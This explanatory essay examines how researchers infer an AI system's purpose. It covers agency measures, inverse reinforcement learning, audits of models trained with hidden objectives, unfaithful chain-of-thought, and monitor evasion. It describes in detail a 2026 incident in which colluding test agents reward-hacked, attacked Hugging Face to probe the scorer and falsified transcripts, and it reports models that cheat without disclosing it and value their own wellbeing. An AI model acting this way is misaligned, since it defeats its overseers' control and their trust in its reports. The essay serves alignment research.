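Suppose a device has one habit for each smell, each of unknown strength, and an agent has an unknown error rate. If every strength and every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the device has a 1/6 probability of making five identical choices in response to one smell. For a mouse that follows the smell, $M_d$ is then 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If cheese is the only goal under consideration, ten correct choices out of ten give $M_g$ = 1/11. The probability that this mouse is an agent is 77%, because one goal explains what would otherwise take two habits. For the mouse that always goes left, $M_d$ is still 1/36 but $M_g$ is 1/2,772, so the probability that it is an agent is about 1%.

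In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with coloured balloons. When it ran in circles, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 900 to one, and they still favoured that description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

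**Adapting to changed effects.** Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfect for blocking it, but it isn't trying to. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In simplified notation, let $\pi_w$ be the rule that a system follows when the world works in way $w$ and the system has had a chance to learn this. It is an agent if

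$$\pi_w \neq \pi_{w'}$$

for some change from $w$ to $w'$ in what its actions bring about.

Suppose somebody crosses the passages so that each door leads to the other compartment. The hungry mouse will eventually learn to choose the door on the side away from the smell. The toy mouse won't, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep switching on the heater even if somebody had altered the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat *together with its designers* is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. For the same reason, they count the training of a network as an agent but generally not the finished network, whose weights no longer change. So AlphaGo's network, which Orseau and colleagues consider a strong candidate for the intentional stance, is not an agent on its own by this definition.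 Language models are harder to classify, because their weights are also fixed but they adapt to information about the world in a prompt.

**Degrees of goal-directedness.** MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, compared with guessing at random. A goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value. For a choice $D$ between two doors, made after a smell $S$, the measure is

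$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac12\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is how a mouse with goal $U$ would behave, and $\beta$ is how reliably it picks the better door. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best $\beta$ makes $\pi_\beta$ do the same, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two doors, and one that always goes left scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

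The score depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly directed towards being on the left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. Easy goals score low. When they widened the target area in a small grid world, even a system that always chose the best route scored lower, because reaching a large target is weak evidence of aiming at it.

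**Intention.** Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention behind a particular choice. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would have made some other action just as good. Write $\pi$ for what the agent does, $\hat\pi$ for an alternative, and $Y$ for a set of outcomes. The agent intended $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ held as it is under } \pi]$$

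and no smaller part of $Y$ would do. (The full definition also covers outcomes that the agent intends only in some circumstances.)

Suppose the cheese is on the right, and the hungry mouse goes there and steps on a board that rings a bell. The cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and the longer walk subtracts 0.1, so going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0. If the mouse were sure to get the cheese either way, going left would be worth 1 and it would go left, so it intended to get the cheese. If the bell were sure to ring either way, going left would still be worth 0 and the mouse would still go right, so it didn't intend to ring the bell.

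Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who don't know the agent's utilities. They hold the outcome fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. A game-playing network trained with a coin always at the far end of the level kept running to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. When they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept dropping them when the user said "apple" instead.

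| Test | Hungry mouse | Toy mouse | Always goes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orseau and colleagues: probability of being an agent | 77% | 77% | 1% |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt to crossed passages | yes | no | no |
| MacDermott and colleagues: directedness towards cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ward and colleagues: changes its route if cheese is certain | yes | no | no |

The hungry mouse and the toy made exactly the same ten choices. Only the tests that change the world can tell them apart.

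Those tests can mislead too. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because its behaviour changed once his knowledge was certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised the instructions all along, and the new wording may have made it put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The test assumes that the observer's change affects only the outcome in question, which is hard to ensure when every change also alters the prompt.

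### Whether purposes are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Another is that the usual models assume a single agent. If two mice compete, each has to guess both what the other will do and what the other is guessing, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

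The two-door example partly supports them. If the observer adds "be behind the left door" to the list of possible goals and gives it the same weight as cheese, the figure for the mouse that always goes left rises from 1% to 62%, while the figure for the mouse that follows the smell falls from 77% to 62%.

But a measurement that depends on the question can still be objective once the question is fixed. A train's speed, for example, depends on what it is measured against, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Many of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard raise can also be tested by experiment, such as by replacing the cheese with cream cheese. Their argument is strongest where no feasible experiment can distinguish between two goals.

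### What a machine's inner states are about

If a machine's behaviour is consistent with several goals, a natural next step is to look for the goal in its internal states. That requires some account of what makes an internal state *about* cheese.

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever approach this from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. Philosophers developed the view for people, and Cappelen and Dever try to remove its specifically human features so that it also applies to machines. One of their examples is a program that scores loan applicants.

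Suppose two lenders' networks have identical weights by coincidence. The first was trained on records of who repaid, and the second on records of which applicants a prejudiced clerk approved. An externalist can hold that the same score is about the risk of default in the first network and about the clerk's approval in the second. If that is right, studying the weights alone would not reveal what either score means.

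Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on a system's internals. He argues that people need to know its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, as well as its concepts. If the concepts of killing and of people are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill people or a ban on doing so. Identifying the complete proposition would still leave open whether the system has a war as a goal or merely believes that one has begun. His long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

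Chalmers expects such a log to rely on two principles: a state represents whatever it reliably tracks (the information principle) and whatever it makes the system act on (the use principle). He avoids disputes about whether machines have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of 70 degrees. He answers externalists by letting the interpreter take the system's surroundings into account, or settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

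Existing methods provide only parts of a log. Probes can recover belief-like states, such as a representation of where the pieces are in a board game, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. He thinks patching, which researchers have used to locate facts in a network, could perhaps be extended by having the model complete sentences about its goals. A model's written reasoning is in complete sentences and may state goals, but it can misdescribe the process that produced the answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. While a language model moved through a grid towards a target, its activations contained a rough map of its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is evidence that the model represented the target, but it doesn't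 establish that the model wanted to reach it.

### When an ascription is wrong

Suppose somebody claims that the network in the maze wants the cheese. Each view gives a different reason for rejecting the claim:

| View | The claim is wrong if |
| --- | --- |
| Dennett | Another goal, or no goal, predicts the mouse's moves better |
| Orseau and colleagues | Fixed reactions explain the moves better than the goal does |
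| Kenton and colleagues | The network would not adapt if its moves had different effects |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The goal predicts the moves no better than chance |
| Ward and colleagues | Guaranteeing the cheese would not have made another route as good |
| Cappelen and Dever | The network's history connects its states to something else, such as the corner |
| Chalmers | No state tracks the cheese and guides the mouse to it, or the network represents the cheese without having it as a goal |

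The claim that the network wants the cheese fails on Kenton and colleagues' account because the trained network no longer learns. On Dennett's account, it fails in the mazes where "it wants to reach the corner" predicts the mouse's behaviour better. The best evidence for the claim is the cheese channels, which satisfy both of Chalmers's principles because they track the cheese and editing them changes where the mouse goes.

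Even so, we can't tell from the edits which attitude the researchers changed. They may have given the network a new goal, or left it with the goal of reaching cheese and given it a false belief about where the cheese is. The mouse would set off for the same square either way.

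## Inferring a system's purpose from evidence

An agent's behaviour, like the edits to the maze network, can leave its goal uncertain, because behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs and how well it chooses its actions.

### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer sees the behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards. A reward $R$ fits the behaviour $\pi$ if

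$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

A reward that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every alternative is also worth zero and the agent has no reason to act differently.

Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose a courier always takes a bridge with a £5 toll instead of a free ferry that is ten minutes slower. She may think a minute is worth more than 50p, or she may dislike boats. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This eliminates the zero reward, for which the margin is zero, but provides no new evidence about the courier.

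New situations do provide evidence. If she still takes the bridge when the toll is £8 but switches to the ferry at £9, and cares only about time and money, a minute is worth between 80p and 90p to her. A ferry as fast as the bridge would test whether she dislikes boats. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who can watch an agent in enough different environments can work out its rewards, apart from changes that don't affect its choices, such as doubling every reward. Their result assumes that the agent chooses optimally in every environment.

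### An agent that may be irrational

People and trained networks make mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and can be rational, biased or perverse. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is a great advantage.

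Suppose the courier takes the bridge when the toll is low and the ferry when it is high. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for each of those choices and 0 for the alternatives. At least three accounts fit her:

| Account | Reward | Planner | Low toll | High toll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | $R$ | Picks the option with the highest reward | Bridge | Ferry |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Bridge | Ferry |
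| Rule-following | 0 | Takes the bridge if the toll is low and the ferry if it is high, whatever the reward | Bridge | Ferry |

The anti-rational courier always chooses what she hates most, and the rule-follower wants nothing. Both accounts seem absurd, but they make the same predictions as the rational account in every possible situation, so watching the courier for longer cannot rule them out.

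The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Anyone who has a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ can work out the behaviour $\pi$ by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program. Anyone who has the behaviour can build the rule-following account from it with another short program. So

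$$K(\text{rule-following account}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two extra programs. The rule-following account is therefore never much longer than the true one, however simple the true one is. The anti-rational account costs about two minus signs. A preference for simplicity can't even tell an agent's reward from its exact opposite.

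Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for human beings the reasonable account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include which of a person's choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment, for example, people offered different prices for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to include even the detail that the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this part of the argument a conjecture. The rest also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true account is a single symbol.

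The three accounts predict the same behaviour, so choosing between them doesn't matter for predicting the agent as it is, but it does matter for helping or improving the agent. When Leela's network ranked a pawn capture above an immediate checkmate, its goal may have been to win and it misjudged the position, or its goal may have been a longer game and it judged the position correctly. Better planning would lead it to find the checkmate in the first case and avoid it more reliably in the second. A wrong guess about the goal can also lead to a large loss for someone acting on an agent's behalf, because whatever they do, some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour makes their loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

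### Assumptions that restore an answer

To infer a system's purpose from its behaviour, an observer needs assumptions that he can't get from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

A common assumption is that agents are noisily rational. For some positive $\beta$, such an agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

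If the courier takes the bridge on 80% of days, then $\beta$ times the difference in reward between bridge and ferry is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so the observer learns that she prefers the bridge and roughly how strongly. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the anti-rational courier. But the method treats every repeated choice as a preference. The observer would conclude that a smoker who has failed to quit ten times wants to smoke, and would become more certain with each failure.

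In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues dealt with some errors of this kind by modeling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferring them together with the preferences. This works if the observer has a good list of biases. Psychologists have studied human biases for decades, but nobody has a comparable list for trained networks, and there is little reason to expect the two lists to match.

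With a machine, the observer can also use the fact that somebody built it. But even in a simple video game, a trained system can pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

### The coin and the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters towards a coin at the right-hand end of a level. Langosco's team, which trained the maze mouse, also trained an agent on CoinRun in 2022, with a reward for getting the coin. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end instead would have given it the same reward in every training level, so training on more such levels could not have distinguished the two goals.

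When the coin was moved, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. It still avoided obstacles and monsters competently, so a general loss of ability in unfamiliar levels can't explain the result. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made this behavior much less common.

Moving the coin ruled out the hypothesis that the agent's goal is to get coins, but "reach the end", "reach the last wall" and "keep going right" all remained possible. Levels that end on the left would distinguish "keep going right" from the other two. An observer can keep running such tests as long as he can think of goals that would produce different behavior in a situation he can build. He can list the plausible goals in CoinRun in a few minutes, but with a language model he may not think of the right one.

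### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can practise inferring a model's purpose on models whose purpose somebody already knows. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an audit of a language model that they had trained to have a hidden objective. They invented 52 biases of the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model first on synthetic documents describing these biases and then to exploit most of them. The model also exploited some biases that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

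Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging, though four teams are too few to determine which kind of access mattered most. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases. If a model picked up an objective by accident, its training data would contain no such documents.

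Later work has replaced the human teams with AI agents, which allows many more attempts:

- In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent found the root cause of this model's behaviour in 13% of investigations, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel ones.
- AuditBench, a benchmark published in early 2026, contains 56 models with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, which they don't confess to when asked. Behaviours planted with synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted with examples of the behaviour. The investigating agent did best with tools that generate varied prompts, and tools that worked well alone often didn't help it.
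- In May 2026, Anthropic gave agents the texts that its natural language autoencoders write about a model's activations. They found a planted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents that used other interpretability tools.

With success rates like these, a clean audit is weak reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such an objective 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

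$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.58}{0.1 \times 0.58 + 0.9} \approx 6\%$$

A real objective might also be harder to find than a planted one, since nobody would know what success looks like.

### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people could use this reasoning to infer a model's purpose if it is faithful. Several studies have tested faithfulness by giving a model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions that reason.

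In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for A.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six environments where they could get the reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned the cheat less than 2% of the time.

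Models can also be inconsistent when nobody has given them a hint. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered yes both times and justified each answer with different facts. This happened on 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

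These studies mostly show that a model's stated reasoning is incomplete. The absence of a motive from that reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. A stated motive is better evidence that the model has it, though it may still be a rationalisation.

The tests also used hints so simple that a model could follow them without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is much harder for a model to hide its reasoning when it has to write out the steps to solve a problem. They found that models could evade a monitor on such tasks only with substantial help. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about long, complicated plans, which also worry people most. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

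### Changing the situation to test a motive

*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes investigations of models that cheated, reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests or deliberately underperformed. Each act had several possible motives. Reading the model's reasoning was a good way to form hypotheses, and the best way to test them was to alter the prompt or the environment and see whether the behaviour changed.

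Suspicious behaviour sometimes has a mundane explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a case where Gemini 3 Pro's instructions allowed it to use only one tool, and it used another when that tool was broken. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve a weaker model's mathematics, and it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests poor judgement more than a stable intention to cheat.

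As with the tests of GPT-4's intentions, it is hard to know how a change to the prompt has affected the model. Asking Kimi K2 whether it is cheating may remind it of a rule it had overlooked or warn it that somebody is watching. Such a warning would give even a model that meant to cheat a reason to stop.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most important attempt so far to establish the motive of real AI agents. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

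The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Each had to get into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs could not be entered that way, so some agents had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

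METR concluded that the attack seemed to be primarily an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Several observations support this:

- The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, so they had little need for more answers.
- They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and they could have passed by handing in the codes.
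- For more than a day before the attack, most of their messages concerned ways to fool the scorer.
- One of their main organisers joined the attack partly in the hope of reaching the systems that ran the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

METR also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined, at the busiest hour:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
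| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that the main motive was interest in the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents and interest in solutions or earlier records for about 30. But at least 86 must have shown both interests, since 97 showed one and 89 showed the other. METR adds that the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might look at earlier records to find out how the scorer had treated them. Many agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful.

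Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications and METR did not check them in detail. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented what it read. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the only falsifications METR found were obvious tests of the technique.

On the other hand, these agents were planning over several days, and written reasoning should be most informative for this kind of planning. They also discussed cheating openly and apparently assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. An agent trying to make a good impression probably would not have written about cheating.

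### Rival readings

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to the report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. This explanation fits the 89 agents interested in solutions or records, but is harder to reconcile with agents that were already confident their tasks had no solution.

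Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack an extended form of reward hacking, earning a reward by a method the reward's designers never intended. Fortune presents the attack as an effort to cover up earlier cheating. This overlaps with METR's reading, because many agents aimed to hide from the scorer that they had already seen a code.

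The agents may also have been following the group. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents ran experiments for others even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing, which is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only its own score. But an agent that had already given up on its own task had less to lose, and some agents reasoned this way.

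The evidence counts against the more innocent reading that the agents misunderstood the limits of the task. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. In the transcripts METR scanned for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. Großmann's warning against deciding afterwards what was intended doesn't apply, because the limit was written down before the agents started.

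Experiments in a closed simulation could separate the other four readings, because each predicts a different pattern:

| Change | Understand the scorer | Find solutions | Hide earlier cheating | Follow the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give agents the scorer's full code | Stop | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Give them every solution and identify the impossible tasks | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue |
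| Use only agents that have not yet cheated | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Remove all messages from other agents | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |

Real results would be harder to interpret, since an agent can have several motives and a change can affect more than one of them. Giving agents the scorer's code might also look like permission to exploit it. But even a partial pattern would be informative. For example, if most agents kept attacking after getting the code, that would cast serious doubt on METR's reading.

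METR could not run such experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the investigation's terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

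The model's training is the other obvious source of evidence. OpenAI reports that while the research model was being trained, agents had a message board and internet access that OpenAI had not intended. In May, one agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Training may therefore have rewarded looking for outside help when a task seemed impossible. That would explain why the agents searched so widely and cooperated so readily, but not why they focused on the scorer.

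METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Ranking the evidence

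The kinds of evidence differ in how many hypotheses about a purpose they can eliminate. This table puts the most powerful first:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour across varied situations | Any purpose that predicts a different choice in a situation somebody tried | Purposes that differ only in untried situations, and whether an odd choice was a mistake |
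| Internal interventions | That the behaviour depends on a particular internal state, or that it doesn't | States that nobody has found, and whether the altered state was a goal or a belief |
| Training history | Accounts that require something the system never encountered | Which of several equally rewarded purposes it acquired |
| Self-report | Very little unless other evidence supports it | Motives that the system doesn't mention |

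Varied behaviour comes first because one well-chosen situation can rule out many purposes at once, as moving the coin did, and the observer doesn't need to know how the system works. Its main weakness is that a system may detect when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro points out that a system may respond to signs of a test because it has learned the quirks of its tests too well, or because it has a different aim that it pursues elsewhere, and that its behaviour during the test doesn't show which.

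Internal interventions can sometimes tell those two systems apart, but only after somebody has found the right state to alter. They come second because each one tests a single proposed mechanism. Training history comes third. An observer could have told from CoinRun's training records that the coin was always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the agent had learned to pursue.

The order is almost reversed for suggesting hypotheses. The model's written reasoning gave investigators their first ideas in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, and training data helped the teams in Anthropic's audit find an objective they might never have guessed. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on the agents' reasoning and their behaviour in a single situation. It is the best-supported explanation so far, but running the research model in the four altered situations would test it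 better than reading more transcripts from the same week.

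## Whether more capable systems have clearer purposes

METR struggled to establish the motives of agents even though it could read their reasoning. Investigators will probably find it harder to anticipate the individual acts of a system more capable than they are, but they may still be able to predict the outcome.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that no one could write such a story. A writer would have to be as clever as the character to work out everything it would do.

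Similarly, a beginner can predict that Leela will win but not which moves it will make. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that believing in a player's skill helps someone predict the result of a game, even if it doesn't change which moves they expect. Someone who can't guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make the same guesses about a lesser grandmaster.

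*Vingean uncertainty* develops this by comparing Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, a beginner estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to do far better.

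Suppose there are 20 legal moves at each turn, the beginner gives each a probability of 5%, and only one of them keeps a winning position. The probability that RandomBlue finds that move ten times in a row is $1/20^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Deep Blue will find it nearly every time. The beginner doesn't know which move it is, but she knows that Deep Blue selects moves to win. An odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas an odd move by Deep Blue probably means that she has misjudged the position.

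To make this forecast, she has to know Deep Blue's goal. If somebody had reversed that goal, Deep Blue would use the same skill to lose. She also has to know that Deep Blue is stronger than its opponent. Leela and Stockfish both try to win, so knowing their goal does little to predict the result of a game between them.

Even then, knowing the goal lets people predict only what the goal mentions. Suppose a hospital gives a very capable system the goal of shortening its waiting list. People can predict that the list will get shorter, but not whether the system will treat the patients or delete their names.

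People can predict some of a system's behavior without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical case in which people find an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that it moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Many goals require energy, so a capable system may seek it whatever its final goal is.

### Yampolskiy's unpredictability argument

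Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
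5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The second step needs a restriction, because someone with a copy of the system can predict its decisions by running the copy. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this restriction in the words "without machine aid". The third step depends on what "intelligent" means, because a person might match the system's decisions in one domain and be far behind it in the others. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as not fully rigorous because of a related doubt about the definition of "superhuman".

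With these repairs, the argument shows that a person can't predict *every* decision, but it leaves open whether she can predict most of them. Even a beginner can predict that Leela will recapture a queen when no other move makes sense, and a superintelligence can't play tic-tac-toe better than a careful child.

The argument also doesn't extend to outcomes. If we replace "decisions" with "results" in the first step, the second step fails, because predicting that Leela will win doesn't enable someone to win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, but he still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because safety may depend on a property that all the unpredicted acts share. For example, if a proven filter removes illegal moves, anyone can predict that Leela will never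 play one.

Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that people could predict a world run by superintelligences from the superintelligences' values. This would work only if those values were fairly stable and people could identify them.

### Evidence that preferences become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

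They then tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. Write $d$ for the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, and $s^2$ for the sum of their variances. The model should then choose the first outcome with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives ½ when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as the first increases relative to the second. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0, a horse 1 and less poverty 2, each with a variance of ½. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, less poverty over the horse 84% of the time, and less poverty over the kayak 98% of the time. The first two comparisons therefore help to predict the third. If the model kept the first two preferences but usually chose the kayak over less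 poverty, no set of utilities would fit its choices.

Larger and more capable models fitted this pattern better on several measures:

- **Cycles.** A model has circular preferences if it prefers a horse to a kayak, less poverty to a horse, and a kayak to less poverty. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models, the estimated probability was below 1%.
- **Gambles.** The utility of an uncertain outcome came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
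- **Means and ends.** Models increasingly valued a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers gave the situations unrealistic consequences, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.
- **Open questions.** When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

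Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the activations of larger models, so the ranking is not only a summary of the answers.

Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, though this doesn't show that they would resist a change.

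### How much the wording matters

Critics of such surveys object that a model's stated choices depend on how the question is asked. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values that models express in surveys can change substantially with the presentation format.

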